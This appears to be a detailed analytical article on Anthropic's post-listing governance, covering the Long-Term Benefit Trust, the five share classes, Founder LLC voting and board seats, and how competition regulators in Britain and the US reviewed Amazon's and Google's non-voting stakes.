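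Trustees might also be reluctant to act against an investor they had worked for. Anthropic told the CMA in 2024 that it knew of no trustee who had worked at Google, but this offers only limited reassurance. The CMA relied on Anthropic's word, and the statement did not cover Amazon and is now out of date. Of the trustees in office in 2024, only Shah remained in August 2026, and he was still chair in October, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Bernanke, one of the newer trustees, is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and nothing in that career suggests a tie to Amazon or Google.

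The listing replaced the voting rule described here. Founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and Amazon and Google still have no part in that decision.

### Why the Trust does not control supply contracts

Anthropic describes the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. But the trustees can exercise that check only by choosing directors and giving advice. Class T shares generally carry no vote on other company matters, and under the terms in the prospectus the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit points out. Managers negotiate contracts for chips and cloud services, and the board approves the largest ones. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

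The trustees might not learn in time about a proposed contract they would oppose, such as a ten-year cloud deal they thought would make Anthropic too dependent on Amazon. Class T entitles the Trust to advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, but it is unclear whether a large purchase of computing power qualifies. A separate agreement gives the trustees access to information, so they could ask Anthropic for the draft contract. Anthropic may refuse some requests, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

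If the trustees still objected after reading the contract, they could tell the directors. If the directors disagreed, the trustees could replace the ones they had appointed. The new directors could not simply follow the trustees' instructions, because they owe their legal duties to the company and its stockholders. This could take months, and Anthropic might sign the contract in the meantime. A new board could not then cancel the contract just because it disapproved. Most of Anthropic's cloud commitments do not allow cancellation, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes.

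The Trust can best guard against dependence on a few suppliers by choosing directors who worry about it, long before any particular contract comes up. Even those directors might accept a contract they disliked. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME in 2024 that if Anthropic ran short of money, its directors might feel obliged to make a deal with a large technology company. Anthropic believes it must build some of the most advanced models to do useful safety research, so directors appointed by the Trust could reasonably decide that accepting Amazon's or Google's terms was better for the mission than running out of computing power.

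## Who holds the votes under the stock market listing

Anthropic's founders had no special voting power until the listing gave them a majority of the general stockholder vote. According to The Legal 500, the first confidential draft of the prospectus left control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic added the founders' Class F share in a later draft. Before the prospectus became public, Weinberg and Pau reported that Anthropic wanted the extra votes to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholders. Amazon and Google already had no votes, but the change affects whom they would have to persuade to change Anthropic's course.

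### The five classes of stock

| Class | Holder | Economic claim | Votes | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | Full | One a share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters | Ends with Class F |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | None | 50.1% of the general vote | Ends some time after fewer than three founders remain |
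| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one | None, but a share generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general vote | None |

The general vote covers matters that Anthropic puts to its stockholders as a whole, such as a merger or the election of directors the Trust does not choose.

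Employees receive Class E, the most unusual of the five classes, almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. Those who pledged more would therefore have more Class E votes. Rijo found in the prospectus exhibits that employees who join a competitor lose the stock.

### How Founder LLC decides its vote

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how the LLC should use its Class F share, regardless of how much Anthropic stock they own. Four of them can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

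Suppose stockholders are electing a director, and four founders support the candidate while three oppose her. Founder LLC casts its entire 50.1% of the vote for the candidate instead of splitting it four to three, so she wins even if every Class A share is voted against her.

Libnanews reports that the founders can vote their personal Class A shares however they like. Each founder has about 240 million of these shares, roughly 3.1% of the class after the enlarged offering and 1.6% of the general vote. When all seven founders agree, they have about 61% of the general vote.

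If no position has a majority among the founders, for example because one abstains and the others split three to three, Founder LLC generally divides its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. A 60–40 split among Class A holders would then produce a 60–40 split overall, so they would decide the result. The rule applies only if enough votes are present for a quorum.

Libnanews reports that some decisions inside Founder LLC require more than a simple majority, but does not list them. This could give Class A holders more influence. For example, if a decision needed the support of five founders, three could block agreement, which might leave the outcome to the Class A holders.

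### Why new shares do not dilute the 50.1%

An ordinary majority stockholder's percentage of the votes falls when a company issues new shares to other people. Someone with 50.1 of 100 votes would have 41.8% after the company issued shares carrying another 20 votes. The Class F share protects Founder LLC from this because its voting weight is adjustable.

There are about 7.7 billion Class A shares, so the Class F share has about 7.73 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would have about 8.73 billion votes, still 50.1% of the total. Each founder's personal stake would fall from about 3.1% of Class A to about 2.8%, and other existing shareholders would be diluted in the same proportion.

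Gifts to charity do not reduce the 50.1% either. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. A founder could give away 98% and still keep a say in the Class F vote, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### The seven board seats

The Tech Portal reports that the Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Class F and Class A holders together elect the other three, so Founder LLC can choose all three with its 50.1%. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) named the people on the board six weeks before the listing.

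| Seats | Who elects them since the listing | Directors in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Four | The Trust, through Class T | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |
| Three | Class F and Class A together | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi |

Before the listing, common stockholders elected the two Amodeis and holders of voting preferred stock elected Razavi. Outside investors therefore lost the one seat they could fill without the founders' agreement. Anthropic had not announced who appointed Liddell, and loops assigned him to the Trust by elimination. Liddell, rather than Daniela Amodei, is therefore the most likely fourth member of the majority that the Trust's appointees gained in April 2026.

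Jay Kreps left his board seat in May. Until the Trust fills it, the Trust's appointees can at most tie a vote against the other three directors. The certificate in force in October still let the chief executive break most ties.

The Trust may not fully control one of the four seats. thezvi calls that seat "trickier" than the others, but other accounts of the prospectus treat all four alike. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Trust as "generally" able to elect and remove these directors, which allows for an exception but doesn't confirm one. An exception for even one seat could matter, because four is the smallest majority of seven. If the founders had to approve one of the Trust's choices, the Trust could freely choose only three directors, the same number as Founder LLC.

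The Trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, according to The Standard. Its audit and compensation committees have only independent directors. Narasimhan and Liddell, who both apparently hold Trust seats, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

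### Who must agree to three large decisions

| Decision | Who must agree | Can Amazon or Google vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the chief executive | A majority of the board | No |
| Sell the company through a merger | The board, then a majority of the general vote, which Founder LLC has on its own | Normally no |
| Reduce the Trust's powers | Reportedly the founders and employees together; otherwise probably the Trust itself | No |

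The Trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the four directors it elects could outvote the other three. Amodei is one of those three and would probably have to stay out of the vote because of his conflict of interest, so even three Trust appointees could outvote the remaining two directors. If the Trust's appointees refused to act, the trustees could replace them, but the new directors would make their own decision.

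Founder LLC has no vote on the dismissal and cannot remove the Trust's directors afterwards. But it could keep Amodei on the board as an ordinary director, because it controls the election for his seat.

The old 61% rule for certain board decisions might have made a dismissal harder, but loops found that the September 2026 certificate no longer contained it.

Selling the company through a merger requires the board's approval and then a majority of the outstanding votes. The Trust's four appointees can block a sale on the board if they all vote together, and Founder LLC can block one in the stockholder vote, so a bidder usually needs the support of both groups. If the founders could not agree, the Class A holders would decide.

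A bidder could not bypass the founders by buying up Class A shares either. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that its structure could hinder an unwanted merger or takeover offer, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report.

Google normally could not vote against a sale of Anthropic to Amazon, even though the sale would give a competitor control of one of Google's largest cloud customers.

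**Changing the Trust's powers.** Amazon and Google also cannot vote on a change to the Trust's right to elect directors, because it would not alter any right of Class N. It is harder to establish who can.

### The claim that founders and employees can overrule the Trust

thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust together with the employees. The description of Class E on the prospectus cover is consistent with this. Employees vote only on "certain limited matters", and a change to the Trust's powers is an obvious candidate. But the cover does not list those matters, and news reports on the filing do not give the percentages required. The claim is plausible, but the exact thresholds remain unconfirmed.

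By September 2026 Anthropic's certificate no longer let stockholders override the Trust, even at the old thresholds of 75% and 85%, according to loops. It allowed Anthropic to convert Class T into ordinary common stock, which would have ended the Trust's right to elect directors, but only with the consent of the Trust and of large majorities of several share classes. loops inferred that any way to overrule the trustees had to be in the Trust Agreement, which was still private.

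Delaware law strengthens that inference because it protects the special rights of Class T as it does those of Class N. The right to elect a majority of the board is plainly one of Class T's special rights, so by default the Trust, as the only holder of Class T, could veto an amendment removing it. An override therefore needs a way around the veto. For example, the Trust Agreement might require the trustees to consent once enough founders and employees had voted for a change, or it might let those voters replace the trustees.

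Anthropic filed the Trust Agreement and the founders' agreement with the prospectus as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2, so the thresholds are probably in one of them or in the new charter. The thresholds determine how much protection the Trust has. If four founders and half of the Class E votes were enough, the founders could overrule the trustees with fairly modest support from their staff. If the rule required six founders and 85% of the Class E votes, two founders could block the change, and so could employees with just over 15% of the Class E votes.

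Employees may not be a reliable check on the founders. The founders run the company that employs them, and an employee who leaves for a competitor loses the vote. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. But Class E gives the most votes to employees who have promised the most stock to charity. They have less to gain personally from a higher share price than colleagues who kept all their stock, so they may be more willing to side with the trustees in a dispute over safety.

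Outside investors seem to have lost influence over the Trust, whatever the thresholds are. If thezvi's reading is correct, founders who want to change the Trust's powers now need support from employees instead of investors.

### When the founders' control ends

Class F has no fixed expiry date. It ends mainly because founders leave, in a process that IBTimes Australia and Libnanews both describe:

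1. Membership of Founder LLC falls below three, which means that at least five of the seven founders have left it.
2. It stays below three for 90 consecutive days.
3. A transition period of 450 days begins.
4. Anthropic redeems Class F and Class E, meaning that it takes the shares back, and pays nothing for them.

If a fifth founder left on 1 January 2030, for example, the transition would begin around 1 April 2030 and end around 25 June 2031, almost 18 months after the departure. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

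The sunset would not begin while Founder LLC still had three members, and two of them would form a majority. Unless the quorum or supermajority rules prevented it, those two people could direct 50.1% of the general vote for as long as the third remained a member.

After the redemption, Class A would have the entire general vote and elect the three directors whom Founder LLC now controls. The Trust would continue to elect the other four, because Class T does not expire with Class F. The trustees would therefore have more power than any other group. The employees' votes would disappear too, so founders and employees could no longer together overrule the trustees. Class T has its own amendment rules, and it is unclear how much say Class A holders would have under them.

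The board would also change to staggered elections. Directors would serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size, with only one group up for election each year. With seven directors, the groups would probably have two, two and three members.

Staggered elections would matter most if Class T had also ended and Class A holders elected the whole board. A hostile investor who won every seat up for election in one year would have elected only two or three directors, and would have to win again the next year to reach a majority of four. Even then, the directors would have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, The Standard reports.

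Published accounts mention no vote for Amazon or Google after the sunset. Their Class N shares would remain non-voting, but selling them would give the buyers more voting power than it does now. If Amazon sold its whole block to outside buyers, they would get about 20% of the general vote instead of 10%, because Founder LLC would no longer take half.

### Protection for the mission or power for the founders

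In its prospectus, Anthropic defends the structure by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure that Anthropic's systems were safe before training and deploying them. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If a delay cost billions in revenue, such a promise would be harder to keep at a company whose investors can replace its directors.

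The founders also share their power. The Straits Times contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, which concentrated control in Elon Musk, and notes that the seven founders have stayed together since they started the company. Dario Amodei needs the support of at least three other founders to direct the Class F vote, and the others can outvote him.

Buyers of Class A shares also knew the terms, because Anthropic put the arrangement in its charter and described it on the cover of the prospectus before it sold any stock to the public. The Legal 500 contrasts this with the internet company Cloudflare, whose founders are in court in Delaware because they tried to add similar control seven years after its listing. That early disclosure is a good answer to stockholders who complain that the founders have too many votes, but not to members of the public whom Anthropic's AI might harm, because they never agreed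 to the terms.

Protos argues, by contrast, that public stockholders have to trust that the founders are suitable, because they cannot remove the founders "no matter how fervently they vote". Anthropic warns that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders.

The founders' financial stake will also become much smaller than their share of the vote. They now own about 12.5% of the outstanding stock, and would own about 2.5% after giving away 80% of their shares. A smaller stake gives them less reason to put profit ahead of safety, but they would also lose less money if they made a bad decision. Dario Amodei has irrevocable proxies to vote shares owned by two charities. If later gifts come with similar proxies, the founders could keep voting the shares they give away.

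Some investors care about safety too. The Straits Times reports that activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and that Meta resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Anthropic's structure would let its founders ignore such a proposal as easily as a demand for higher profits. The structure therefore protects the mission only if the founders are more careful than the investors they can outvote.

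Evidence from other companies does not settle this. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The extra votes may not have caused the difference, because founders of especially promising companies can more easily demand them. The figures also measure returns to investors, so they don't show whether extra votes make a company more careful with a dangerous technology.

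Even without Class F, the Trust was a strong defence against investors. It elected most of the board, so hostile Class A holders could have won at most three seats. Class F gives the founders control of those three seats, mergers and most charter amendments. This protects the mission somewhat further, but it increases the founders' power much more.

That power is not entirely "unchecked" as long as the Trust can appoint directors willing to dismiss the chief executive. The check would be stronger if the trustees filled the vacant board seat, and weaker if the founders could easily win an employee vote to overrule them. It also depends on the trustees' judgment about AI. thezvi considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the backgrounds of its four current members support that view. Neil Buddy Shah works in global health, Richard Fontaine is a national security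 specialist, Ben Bernanke is an economist and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist. They may be good at recognising a conflict of interest or a reckless financial decision, but would probably need outside advice to judge whether a new model was safe to release.

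## How competition law shaped and tested the terms

Amazon and Google had their own reasons to accept shares without votes. Competition law is more lenient towards an investor with neither votes nor a board seat, although regulators can still review the investment. British and American regulators have examined both partnerships, and for almost four months the US government wanted a court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic.

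### Which purchases require a filing

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before a large purchase of assets or voting securities. In 2026 the threshold is a little over $130 million. The companies must then usually wait 30 days, which gives the agencies time to demand documents and, if they object, to go to court before the deal closes.

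Voting securities let their owner vote for directors, either now or after conversion, so a note that converts into voting shares counts as one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acquisitions of convertible voting securities* (1978) still lets an investor buy such a note without filing, whatever its dollar value. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conversion and acquisition*, converting the note is itself an acquisition, so the investor may have to file and wait before it receives the voting shares.

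| What the investor buys | Filing at purchase | Filing at conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Voting shares above the size threshold | Yes, unless an exemption applies | Not applicable |
| Notes or shares that it can convert into voting shares | No | Possibly |
| Notes or shares that can never give it a vote | No | No |

Amazon's and Google's investments belong in the last row, because their notes convert only into non-voting stock. Class N shares become voting shares when sold, but the buyer gets the votes. Google could therefore pay $10 billion for Class N shares at the listing without a filing. If it had spent the same amount on Class A shares, it would almost certainly have had to notify the agencies first. An outside buyer of a large block of Amazon's Anthropic shares would probably have to file, because it would receive Class A shares.

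The exemption can cover a large stake in a company. In a 1999 letter, lawyers described a client that had paid $22.9 million for non-voting convertible preferred stock, about 32% of another company's capital. FTC staff had agreed with the lawyers' conclusions, including that the purchase had needed no filing.

An investor cannot always avoid the rules by replacing votes with contractual rights. In an email exchange, FTC (2001) staff treated nominally non-voting convertible shares as voting securities because their owner had a contractual right to elect directors. Later replies were more permissive. FTC (2006) staff applied the exemption to an investor that could designate 40% of a board, and a lawyer writing to the FTC (2012) described the staff's position as applying to a right to appoint half or more. The FTC warns that these informal replies do not necessarily reflect the Commission's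 position.

If the filing rules worked in 2023 as the later replies describe, Amazon could have taken one seat on Anthropic's five-member board that year without turning its notes into voting securities. The rules therefore help explain why Amazon and Google accepted non-voting shares, but not why neither has a board seat.

### Directors shared between competitors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law, generally forbids one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. The federal antitrust agencies also apply the ban when a company sends two different people to represent it on the two boards. A violation does not require proof that anyone shared secrets or agreed on prices.

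Amazon, Google and Anthropic all sell AI models, so an Amazon or Google executive on Anthropic's board would have been an obvious target for a complaint. But Section 8's ban has exceptions for small overlaps. One applies if competing sales are less than 2% of either company's total sales. Amazon had revenue of $575 billion in 2023, so this exception would have applied unless its competing sales reached about $11.5 billion. Its own AI models cannot have earned nearly that much that year, although a regulator might have tried to count some of its cloud business as well. Section 8 therefore made a board seat risky for Amazon but may not have prohibited it.

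The statute does not mention board observers, but an observer would still have given a competitor access to confidential plans, which could create legal problems under other parts of antitrust law. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI provides a comparison. According to the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), one person sat on both companies' boards at the same time for more than three years. Microsoft later had an observer at OpenAI, and gave up that position in July 2024 while regulators were examining the partnership.

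### Merger law applies to shares without votes

A company that does not have to notify regulators before buying shares can still be sued over the purchase. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits buying all or any part of another company's stock if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. It sets no minimum percentage and does not exclude non-voting stock. It exempts shares bought solely for investment, but only if the owner does not use them, "by voting or otherwise", to reduce competition. Amazon and Google might struggle to rely on that exemption because they also supply Anthropic and compete with it.

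In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that a stake can lessen competition even if its owner has no control. Dairy Farmers of America, a milk cooperative, owned about half of each of two dairies that competed to sell milk to schools. After the government sued, the cooperative gave up its votes in one of them. The trial judge thought this solved the problem, but the appeals court disagreed, and the cooperative later agreed to sell its interest in that dairy.

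In an older case, the chemical company du Pont owned about 23% of General Motors, which bought its paint and fabrics. Du Pont had acquired the shares between 1917 and 1919. The government sued in 1949, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the suit was not too late. A lower court then let du Pont keep the shares if it gave up most of their votes, but in 1961 the Supreme Court ordered a complete sale.

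The two cases rule out the argument that merger law never applies to shares without votes, but they don't make Amazon's or Google's stake illegal. Du Pont's shares had carried votes for decades, and the milk cooperative owned a much larger percentage than either company owns of Anthropic. The government would still have to prove probable harm in a particular market.

### Legal effects and likely motives

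These terms have clear legal benefits, but no published document establishes that Amazon or Google chose them for that reason. FTC staff came closest to describing a motive when they attributed the revival of technology partnerships partly to "increased merger scrutiny", but they were writing about AI deals generally. The large technology companies knew the limits of the filing rules. An earlier FTC study found that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made 616 acquisitions between 2010 and 2019 that they did not have to report.

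Anthropic had its own reasons to withhold votes. It was planning the Long-Term Benefit Trust when Google invested, and a large outside shareholder with votes could have interfered with that plan. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also held non-voting stock in Anthropic, although it did not develop AI models and its investment raised no comparable competition problem. This suggests Anthropic would have wanted non-voting terms even without antitrust law. Most likely, the terms suited both sides, and competition law made Amazon and Google less inclined to contest them.

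The ownership caps are harder to connect to a particular rule. Google's 14.99% limit would fit the CMA's merger guidance, which says the CMA may examine a 15% shareholding for signs of influence. It would also fit a Delaware takeover law that restricts some deals with holders of 15% of a company's voting stock, though Google has no voting stock. Amazon's 12% limit does not match the 15% threshold in either.

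### What the CMA decided about each partnership

Under the British rules that applied in 2024, the CMA could review a partnership as a merger only if the investor had gained at least material influence over the other company and the deal passed a size test. To pass, either the target's UK turnover had to exceed £70 million or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA had four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation.

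Material influence means the ability to affect how a company runs its business and pursues its commercial goals. An investor may get this influence from its votes, especially if it can block decisions that need a 75% majority. It may also come from directors, from the investor's reputation among other shareholders, or from supplying something the company cannot do without. The CMA considers these sources together and looks at how the relationship works in practice, so an investor with only non-voting shares could still have material influence.

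| Question | Google, November 2024 | Amazon, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the investor have material influence? | No | Not decided |
| Did Anthropic's UK turnover exceed £70 million? | No | No |
| Did the two companies supply at least 25% of a product or service? | Not decided | No basis found for a yes |
| Could the CMA review the deal as a merger? | No | No |

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cleared only Google of having material influence over Anthropic, though it is often said to have cleared both companies. It ended its review of Amazon after the size test, without deciding whether Amazon had such influence, and recorded that Amazon had "consistently stated" that it did not. The CMA did not decide whether either partnership harmed competition, because it would have reached that question only after establishing that it could review the deal.

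The difference in the size test probably reflects how prominent Google's and Amazon's own models were. In 2024 Gemini and Claude were two of the world's leading model families, so Google and Anthropic might together have passed 25% on some measure. Amazon's Titan models were much less prominent.

For Google, the Competition and Markets Authority went through the possible sources of influence one by one:

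- **Votes and directors.** Google had neither, and its notes would convert only into more non-voting shares.
- **Consultation.** Google could advise Anthropic's managers, but so could other investors whose interests might differ from Google's.
- **Expertise.** Google's standing in AI might have led other shareholders to follow its opinion. But Amazon had similar standing, and most of the other investors were sophisticated or had technical knowledge of their own.
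- **Computing power.** Google was an important supplier, but Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider.
- **Distribution.** Anthropic sold Claude through Google's cloud, Amazon's cloud and its own service.
- **Funding.** Anthropic continued to raise money from a range of investors.

None of the contracts required Anthropic to get Google's consent for a commercial decision. The CMA noted that a supplier can have material influence even without an exclusive contract, so it also checked the companies' internal documents and found no sign of such influence in them. This makes the decision fairly convincing for the period it covers. However, the CMA redacted the percentage of computing power that Anthropic bought from each supplier, so readers cannot judge how close the case was.

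Much of this reasoning would not carry over to Amazon. The CMA doubted Google's influence partly because Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon for cloud services. That reliance could support an argument that Amazon did have influence. In the Amazon decision, the CMA wrote that supply and distribution contracts can create material influence if they make a developer dependent enough, a principle it had set out earlier in 2024 in a case about Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The CMA did not apply that principle to Amazon's partnership.

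Anthropic would probably meet the size test in a new review. Britain raised the turnover threshold to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic's sales have grown much faster. Its revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, so a UK share of just 1% would have put it over the new threshold. The Google decision covers the partnership "in its current form", and Google has since invested many times what it had invested by 2024. If a new deal with either company gave the CMA grounds to look again, the CMA would probably have to decide the question about influence that it left open in the Amazon case.

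### What the FTC staff found

When the FTC opened its inquiry in January 2024, Lina Khan, then its chair, said the agency wanted to know whether the deals let dominant companies "exert undue influence or gain privileged access", as Fortune (2024) reported. The FTC used a power to study markets, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

The staff published their report a year later, based on documents the companies had provided up to September 2024. It has much more to say about access than about influence. The staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, but that investors used such rights to different degrees. Much of the valuable information reached the cloud companies through commercial contracts and everyday cooperation. The examples are anonymous, so any of them could concern Microsoft and OpenAI:

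- At least one developer could not release a model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.
- One cloud company saw weekly figures on its partner's revenue.
- One planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models.
- At least one partnership let employees work inside the other company, and one company called this the main way of passing on technical knowledge.

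A board observer might have learned less. If Amazon or Google had any of these arrangements with Anthropic, the lack of a board seat did little to keep it from learning about Anthropic's business.

The staff also described "circular spending", in which a developer returns much of an investment to the investor as payment for cloud services. They could name the companies here because the figures were already public. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion. Google had invested $2.55 billion by the staff's count, and Anthropic had committed to spend more than that with Google, at least $3 billion. Some of the companies' internal documents linked investment to cloud spending, although one company had publicly called them separate decisions.

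In the last part of the report, the staff listed possible harms. Cloud companies might favour their partners when computing power was scarce, developers might find it too expensive to change suppliers, and the cloud companies might use confidential information to build competing products. The staff did not test whether any of this was happening, gather evidence from other companies in the market, or assess whether anyone had broken the law.

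All five commissioners voted to publish the report, but they disagreed about these warnings. In the FTC's press release, Khan said that such partnerships can "create lock-in", deprive start-ups of resources and reveal sensitive information. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, dismissed the part about possible harms as speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it very sceptically. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. But he wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to weaken a competitive threat.

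He and Melissa Holyoak joined each other's statements. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, valued the detail about how the partnerships worked and suggested also asking whether contracts between these companies might lead to AI products that restrict free speech.

Ferguson was right about the limits of the evidence, which the staff acknowledged. His criticism does not affect the staff's description of the contracts, because that came from the companies' own documents. The criticism also mattered in practice, since he became FTC chair three days after the report appeared.

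### The attempt to make Google sell

The most direct threat to either stake came from a case about internet search. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In November the Justice Department and a group of states proposed that Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in companies whose AI products might compete with search, including Anthropic. They also wanted to bar Google from making new investments of that kind. They feared that Google could use such investments to weaken the companies most likely to challenge it.

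Anthropic was not a party to the case, but in a February 2025 court filing it objected that a forced sale would reduce its market value and make it harder to raise money, to the benefit of OpenAI and Microsoft, which had more resources. The argument had some merit. In March 2025 Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. At that price, Google's 14% was worth about $8.6 billion, so Google would have had to find buyers for more than twice as much stock as Anthropic had just sold. If Google had sold at a discount to meet a deadline, new investors might have demanded a similar price. But Anthropic also had an interest in keeping a rich investor that could not vote, which did not necessarily match the public's interest in competition.

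The government dropped the demand that same month. It told the court that, based on evidence from AI companies, a ban on Google's investments might have unintended consequences. Its revised proposal would have let Google keep its stakes but required it to notify the government before making new AI investments.

Mehta announced his remedies in September 2025 and issued the final judgment in December. Google kept Chrome and its stake in Anthropic. The judgment restricts Google's use of exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, browser and Gemini app, and requires Google to share some search data with competitors. Both sides appealed in early 2026. The appeals are unlikely to force Google to sell its Anthropic stake, because the government dropped that request before the remedies trial.

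Mehta was cautious partly because he thought AI companies had begun to compete seriously with Google. He did not have to decide whether they would compete as hard if Google owned part of them, since nobody was still asking him to make Google sell its stakes.

A forced sale today would end Google's financial interest but turn its Class N shares into voting stock. The outside buyers would get about 9% of the general vote, and the founders could still outvote them.

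### How a silent stake can soften competition

The CMA asked whether Google could influence Anthropic. But a stake may also affect how hard Google competes, even if Google never speaks to Anthropic's managers. Suppose Google cuts the price of Gemini and wins a customer from Claude, costing Anthropic $100 of profit. Google bears $13.70 of that loss through its 13.7% stake, so the price cut is slightly less attractive than it would be if Google had no stake.

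The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop analysed this effect in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), comparing a stake without influence, which they called a silent financial interest, with one that gives full control. Their measure extends the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard gauge of concentration that adds up the squares of all companies' market shares. If two companies each have half the market, the index is 50² + 50² = 5,000.

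In the formulas, β is the fraction of the other company's profit that the investor receives, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two companies' market shares in percent. Suppose Google had 30% of a market and Anthropic 20%, both invented figures, and β were 0.137, to match Google's projected stake at the listing.

| Arrangement | Addition to the index | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Silent 13.7% stake | β*s*₁*s*₂ | 0.137 × 600 ≈ 82 |
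| Complete merger | 2*s*₁*s*₂ | 2 × 600 = 1,200 |
| 13.7% stake with full control | (β + 1/β)*s*₁*s*₂ | (0.137 + 7.299) × 600 ≈ 4,462 |

The formulas follow from what each company maximises. In the model, companies choose how much to sell, and when one sells more, the price falls for all of them. Without a stake, Google's profit margin as a fraction of the price is *s*₁/ε, where ε measures how strongly customers respond to price and *s*₁ is now a fraction instead of a percentage. With a silent stake, Google also counts part of Anthropic's loss from a lower price, so it sells a little less and its margin rises to (*s*₁ + β*s*₂)/ε. Weighting the extra part by Google's market share gives β*s*₁*s*₂. Anthropic's managers have no reason to consider Google's profit, so the formula has no second term.

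With full control, Google would also decide how much Anthropic sells. It would receive only 13.7 cents of each dollar Anthropic earned but keep every dollar Gemini earned. It would therefore be willing to give up to $7.30 of Anthropic's profit to gain $1 from Gemini, which is where 1/β comes from. Control with a small stake looks worse than a complete merger in the table because, after a merger, Google would bear all of Anthropic's loss and have less reason to hold Claude back.

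On these figures, full control would add about 54 times as much to the index as a silent stake. The terms that deny Google votes and directors therefore remove most, but not all, of the danger in this model. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US agencies presumed harm when a merger added more than 100 points in an already highly concentrated market. The silent stake adds 82 points, which is below that threshold, but larger market shares could easily push the increase above it.

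With the same market shares, Google's 14.99% ownership cap would keep the addition below 90 points, as long as Google held no unconverted notes. Amazon's 12% cap limits the addition less, because Amazon's interest is 23.8% once its unconverted notes are counted. But Amazon's own models probably have a much smaller market share than Google's. If that share were 5% and Anthropic's were still 20%, Amazon's silent interest would add only about 24 points.

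These numbers depend on several assumptions:

- The companies sell similar products and compete by choosing quantities.
- Google's managers try to maximise Google's total profit, including its part of Anthropic's.
- A silent investor has no effect at all on Anthropic's decisions.
- No new competitor enters the market, and the companies do not cooperate secretly.

AI developers do not fit this description well. They compete heavily through research, their models differ, and a new model can change market shares within months. The economic model also leaves out Google's profit from selling computing power to Anthropic, which gives Google another reason to want Claude to succeed. Google's gains may also come from Anthropic's share price rather than its current profit. At the offering price, Google's stake in Anthropic was worth about $149 billion. If aggressive competition from Gemini reduced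 Anthropic's value by 10%, Google would lose about $15 billion on paper, far more than its share of any profit Anthropic now earns.

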